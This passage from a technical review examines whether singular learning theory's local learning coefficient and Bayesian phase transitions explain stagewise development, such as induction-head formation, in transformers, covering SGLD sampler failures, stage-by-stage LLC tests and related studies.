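Ji and colleagues tested the link between geometry and function in a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They used interventions to identify 26 components (attention heads and MLPs) that help it complete nested brackets, then measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Their main result is that when the trace of a component's Fisher information, another measure of curvature, changed from one checkpoint to the next, the effect of removing that component tended to change with it. The median partial rank correlation between these changes was 0.51 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step.

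That number is based on curvature rather than on SGLD estimates of the LLC. Much of it also reflects a trend across the whole model, because pairing each component's trace with the median removal effect of all components gives 0.50, almost as high.

A quantity closer to the LLC, the number of directions in which the loss constrains a component's weights, did worse for the components that matter most, those in the bracket circuit. Its changes barely tracked the removal effect for these components (0.09), although they did track it for components outside the circuit (0.47). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important as the loss gets steeper along directions that the data already constrain. Since the LLC ignores steepness, it could miss this kind of growth. If induction heads strengthen in the same way, the true LLC would not reflect part of their development.

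Ji and colleagues' more basic criticism of SGLD is that the sampler leaves the area around the checkpoint that it is supposed to explore. They marked out a region in which the model's predictions barely change and ran the standard software at its usual settings, with two step sizes. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. Even with the smaller step size, the median chain moved the weights by about three times their typical size, and at least 21 of 24 test cases gave a negative LLC. Keeping the sampler nearby would take a pull toward the checkpoint about 7,000 times stronger, and the samples would then reflect only that pull, not the loss.

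These failures occurred in Pythia-1B and may not carry over to the two-layer model, which has only about 3 million parameters. Ji and colleagues did not run their test on that model. The pull that Wang and colleagues used would let an otherwise unconstrained weight wander by roughly 0.07, and whether that is far depends on the size of the two-layer model's weights. The estimates for that model agree with ablation, which suggests that they reflect something real about the heads but does not establish that they measure the local geometry in the free energy formula.

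## Does a Bayesian transition stand behind each stage?

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of their toy network and saw it move from pentagons to hexagons. Nobody has done this for the transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), but the paper reports how loss and LLC change in each stage, which allows a weaker test. If we ignore the constant terms, a solution with lower loss can replace an earlier one at some sample size only if its LLC is higher.

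### Seven stages pass and three fail

The loss falls in all ten stages. The LLC rises in seven of them: LM1, LM2, LM4, LM5, LR1, LR2 and LR5. These include LM4, when the induction heads form. In the other three, both quantities fall:

- LM3: loss −0.18, LLC −1.57
- LR3: loss −0.07, LLC −12.3
- LR4: loss −0.05, LLC −44.1

To leading order, therefore, no critical sample size exists for these three stages.

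Passing the test is only weak evidence, because other theories also predict that networks become more complex as they improve. For example, in the theory of deep linear networks, a network learns a series of increasingly accurate and complex approximations of its data. The pattern also appears outside transformers. In the gridworld experiment of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, an agent went through three policies as it learned to find cheese. Each time the policy changed, the agent's regret (the reward it missed) fell sharply and the LLC rose.

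Hoogland and colleagues respond to the three failures by arguing that lowering the LLC also lowers the free energy, so these stages at least move towards higher posterior probability. They call a full theoretical account an open problem. In an appendix, they explain that this response is incomplete because an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the needlessly complex solution in the first place. They suggest that such stages may come from a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient-based training. For example, SGD might reach a solution indirectly and simplify it afterwards. The regression transformer looks like a case of this, since many of its normalisation weights shrink to zero even though it is trained without weight decay.

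The hypothesis could still hold if the constant terms differ enough between solutions. For LM3 to have a crossing at n = 1,000, they would have to favour the earlier solution by about 190. The corresponding difference between the toy model's pentagon and hexagon is 2.75, but the language model has almost 200,000 times as many parameters, so 190 is not absurd. Nobody has estimated these terms for a transformer. Until someone does, appealing to them makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a large enough constant can produce a crossing for any stage.

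### Samples and training steps

Where a crossing exists, it occurs at a certain number of samples, which need not match any point in training. The posterior at n depends only on the n samples and the prior. SGD moves step by step, and how far it gets depends on the learning rate and the starting point. In the toy model, SGD passed through several polygons while n stayed fixed at 1,000.

Hoogland and colleagues' transformers see each training sequence only once, so the number of samples seen grows in proportion to the number of steps. Training steps still can't stand in for the posterior's sample size n, because a lower learning rate would make SGD use more samples to reach the same solution without changing the posterior's critical n.

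A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how far apart the clocks can be. With the published values for LM4, and no constant terms, the free energies cross when

0.40·n = 8.62·ln n.

The larger root is n ≈ 100. The other is just above 1, where a large-n formula doesn't apply. By step 8,500, when LM4 begins, SGD had processed 850,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 870 million tokens. If each token counts as a sample, the posterior would have switched about a tenth of the way through the first sequence.

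The same arithmetic gives crossings at about n = 42 for LM1, 81 for LM2 and 14 for LM5, which is the wrong order. If we compare all the stage boundaries at once, the posterior would shift directly from the solution at the end of LM1 to the one at the end of LM5, at about n = 60, and the solutions in between would never be the most probable.

This is not a fair test of the hypothesis. The LLC estimates are uncalibrated. The sampler ran at nβ = 21.7, a value derived from its batch size of 100 rather than the dataset size. Its pull towards the checkpoint also hides directions that the loss constrains only weakly. The true change in LLC could be far larger than 8.62.

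The loss is also an average per token, and the tokens in a sequence are not independent. If a whole sequence counts as one sample, the gap in loss is about 409 instead of 0.40, and the loss term dominates from the first sequence onwards. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues checked that a proper likelihood gives the same ordering of checkpoints by LLC, but finding a crossing also requires accurate values. The formula also assumes that the checkpoints are minima of the loss, which they probably are not.

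Calibration alone would not close the gap, however. The learning coefficient is at most half the number of parameters (*Math for AI safety*, 2026), or about 1.7 million for this model. Even if LM4 raised the LLC by that much, the crossing would come at about 76 million tokens, which SGD had processed by step 750. To delay the crossing until step 8,500, the constant terms would have to favour the earlier solution by roughly 300 million. So if a Bayesian transition underlies the induction heads, SGD probably makes that transition long after the posterior would. The hypothesis allows this, but something other than the critical sample size must then determine when the heads form.

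### S-shaped curves without a jump

Sudden improvement also has a simpler explanation. Suppose a circuit works only if two parts, with strengths a and b, are both present, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Each part grows in proportion to the strength of the other, so if both start small, progress is slow, then speeds up, then levels off as ab approaches 1. When a = b, the product u = ab follows

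du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

which is the standard S-shaped growth curve. The induction circuit has a similar structure, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

The posterior in this example need not jump. If each parameter has a Gaussian prior with variance s² and the loss is the negative log probability of a sample, the posterior's peak stays at ab = 0 until the number of samples n reaches 1/s². It then moves away from zero continuously, following ab = 1 − 1/(n·s²). An S-shaped loss curve is therefore not evidence that the posterior jumps.

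Several parts of a model can also add up to a sharp change without depending on each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. Their contributions were largely additive, and only the combined effect looked abrupt.

Murfet answered this objection before the transformer results came out. He agreed that toy examples with several components are dynamical transitions. He proposed comparing the estimated LLCs of both solutions to find out whether Bayesian transitions underlie such jumps in realistic networks, where a proof would be hard. He wrote that Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks were not yet established, but that "we can be reasonably confident they exist."

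The two explanations are compatible, since slow growth near a critical point produces the plateau. But the example above shows a problem with Murfet's test. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, so it has no LLC to compare. If transformers also pause near saddles, the LLC estimates on the two sides of a stage may not be the quantities the free energy formula requires.

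### Is the formula accurate for networks of this size?

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, doubts that the formula describes realistic networks even when the learning is Bayesian. In the worst case, the formula could become accurate for a network with very many parameters only when n is exponentially large.

He also points out that the formula depends on exact degeneracy, which a tiny change to the loss can destroy. For example, L = w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² has an LLC of 1, the same as an ordinary bowl. But with far fewer than a million samples, the data barely constrain w₂, and the posterior behaves as if the LLC were ½. A real network has directions at every level of steepness, so there may be no range of n in which a single LLC describes the posterior.

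One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The formula gives a useful prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most singular values instead shrink gradually, roughly as a power law. He argues that treating the small ones as zero then mispredicts how the free energy grows with n. His other example is a network that learns modular addition, where an existing Bayesian theory predicts the free energy correctly without relying on any one degenerate solution.

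Vaintrob admits that worst cases often do not arise in practice, and he values the experiments with LLC estimates. He thinks these experiments measure real statistical properties of a network, much like measuring a material's heat capacity, but do not confirm the expansion around a singularity. If he is right, the LLC curve could be good for detecting developmental stages but useless for calculating when the posterior moves.

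### A solution that training visits and then leaves

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compared two known solutions rather than whatever solutions lie on either side of a plateau. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression, drawing the hidden weights for each sequence from a fixed list of M tasks. A network can solve this with ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, or it can memorise the list and identify which task each sequence comes from. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and storing a longer list should require a more complex network.

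From the free energy formula, they reasoned as follows:

- With few tasks, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so training should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, memorising has the lower loss but the higher LLC, so training should approach ridge regression first and switch later.
- With many tasks, the gain in loss is so small that training should end before the switch.

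The networks behaved this way. For M between 16 and 128, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialised. For M of 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression around the values of M where the temporary solution began to appear.

This is better evidence than a rising LLC within one run, because changing M changes the tradeoff and the training path changes with it. But Carroll and colleagues measured the LLC only at the end of training, so the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many tasks, not from the temporary solution itself. The LLC of the memorising networks also stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because they had memorised the tasks incompletely. Finally, a Bayesian learner would always leave ridge regression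 eventually, but the networks above the threshold showed no sign of doing so. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or a difference between SGD and Bayesian learning.

Their reasoning about small M also makes the three failed stages harder to explain. If training skips a solution that is worse in both loss and LLC, the language model should not have paused at the start of LM3. Carroll and colleagues allow that lower-order terms could explain transitions that reduce complexity.

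Another Bayesian account explains the same switch without the LLC. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a transformer's output as a weighted average of a generalising and a memorising predictor. The weighting depends on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. With three fitted parameters, this model predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of task, without using the networks' weights. The temporary solution is therefore good evidence for a shifting tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity, but it doesn't show that the geometry of the loss landscape is the right measure of simplicity.

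### A predicted jump in one attention head

The closest test of a Bayesian transition in the induction circuit concerns its first half, the previous-token head. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with a single attention head that must output the previous token at each position.

Averaging over the network's weights gives a posterior over attention patterns alone. Because of the task's symmetry, only two patterns matter: attending equally to every position, and attending only to the previous one. In softmax attention, which standard transformers use, the attention from each position must add up to one, so a single number describes the mixture of the two patterns. The negative log posterior then has two main parts, a prior term that penalizes sharp attention and a data term that favors copying more strongly as the number of training sequences,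 P, increases.

The resulting curve has two low points, one near uniform attention and one near copying. At about P = 300, the second becomes deeper than the first, and the most probable pattern jumps from near-uniform attention to near-copying. Physicists call this jump a first-order transition. In the theory, the critical P for long sequences is roughly proportional to L·(ln L)², where L is the sequence length.

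Lavie and colleagues then trained networks with Adam and sampled others with SGLD at many values of P. With both methods, the attention pattern jumped and the loss dropped sharply where the theory predicted, and the boundary moved as expected when they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary size. With linear attention, a simplified variant, uniform attention emerged continuously and copying then gradually replaced it. Whether learning to copy involves a jump therefore depends on the type of attention as well as the task.

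This is stronger evidence than anything from the LLC curves, since the theory predicted where the jump would occur and a posterior sampler confirmed it. But the experiment varied the dataset size P, not the training time. Each point is a separate network at the end of training, so the results show that the final solution changes abruptly with P, but not that a single run jumps between the two patterns. The match with Adam is also not very surprising, because in the limit the theory describes, finding the most probable pattern amounts to gradient descent with weight decay, so both methods should end in the same place.

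The setting is also much simpler than a language model. The network has one layer and receives the correct copied token as its target, whereas a language model gets no such target and learns to copy because copying helps a later head predict the next token. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer transformer the natural next step and say the second layer might change the character of the transition.

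Their theory applies in the limit of a very wide network, much like the theory of modular addition that Vaintrob cites, and it doesn't use the LLC. It therefore supports the idea of Bayesian transitions but not the use of the LLC to find them. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the previous-token heads start to strengthen in LM3, the only language-model stage that fails the LLC test. Measuring the LLC on both sides of the jump at P = 300 would show whether a real Bayesian transition can come with a falling LLC estimate.

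### From SGD to the posterior

Researchers who apply singular learning theory to transformers generally do not claim that SGD is Bayesian learning outside toy models. Carroll and colleagues suppose that some still unknown principle, based mainly on loss and LLC, governs SGD in a similar way.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive a link. They treat SGD late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the LLC describes the shape of the pores. If the process settles into a steady state within some region, the probability of finding SGD at parameters w is proportional to

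exp(−γ·L(w)/D),

where γ is a friction constant and D, the diffusion rate, depends on the LLC. This has the form of a tempered posterior, meaning one in which the data count for more or less than usual. SGD favours some areas more than the true posterior does because it cannot easily reach the others.

To test this, researchers trained many small networks on a simple two-dimensional dataset and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD reached one cluster more often than an SGLD sampler did. After a correction for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009. However, the researchers chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory with the observed SGD solutions, so the close match is partly a result of fitting.

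The result does not extend to the transformers' stages. It covers plain SGD, whereas Hoogland and colleagues trained with variants of Adam. Even for SGD, the abstract of the 2026 conference version says that the steady state describes training only "if it exists". The derivation also assumes that the LLC is roughly constant within the region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect to hold away from phase transitions. The result may therefore describe how SGD spreads out within one solution, but not how it moves from one solution to the next.
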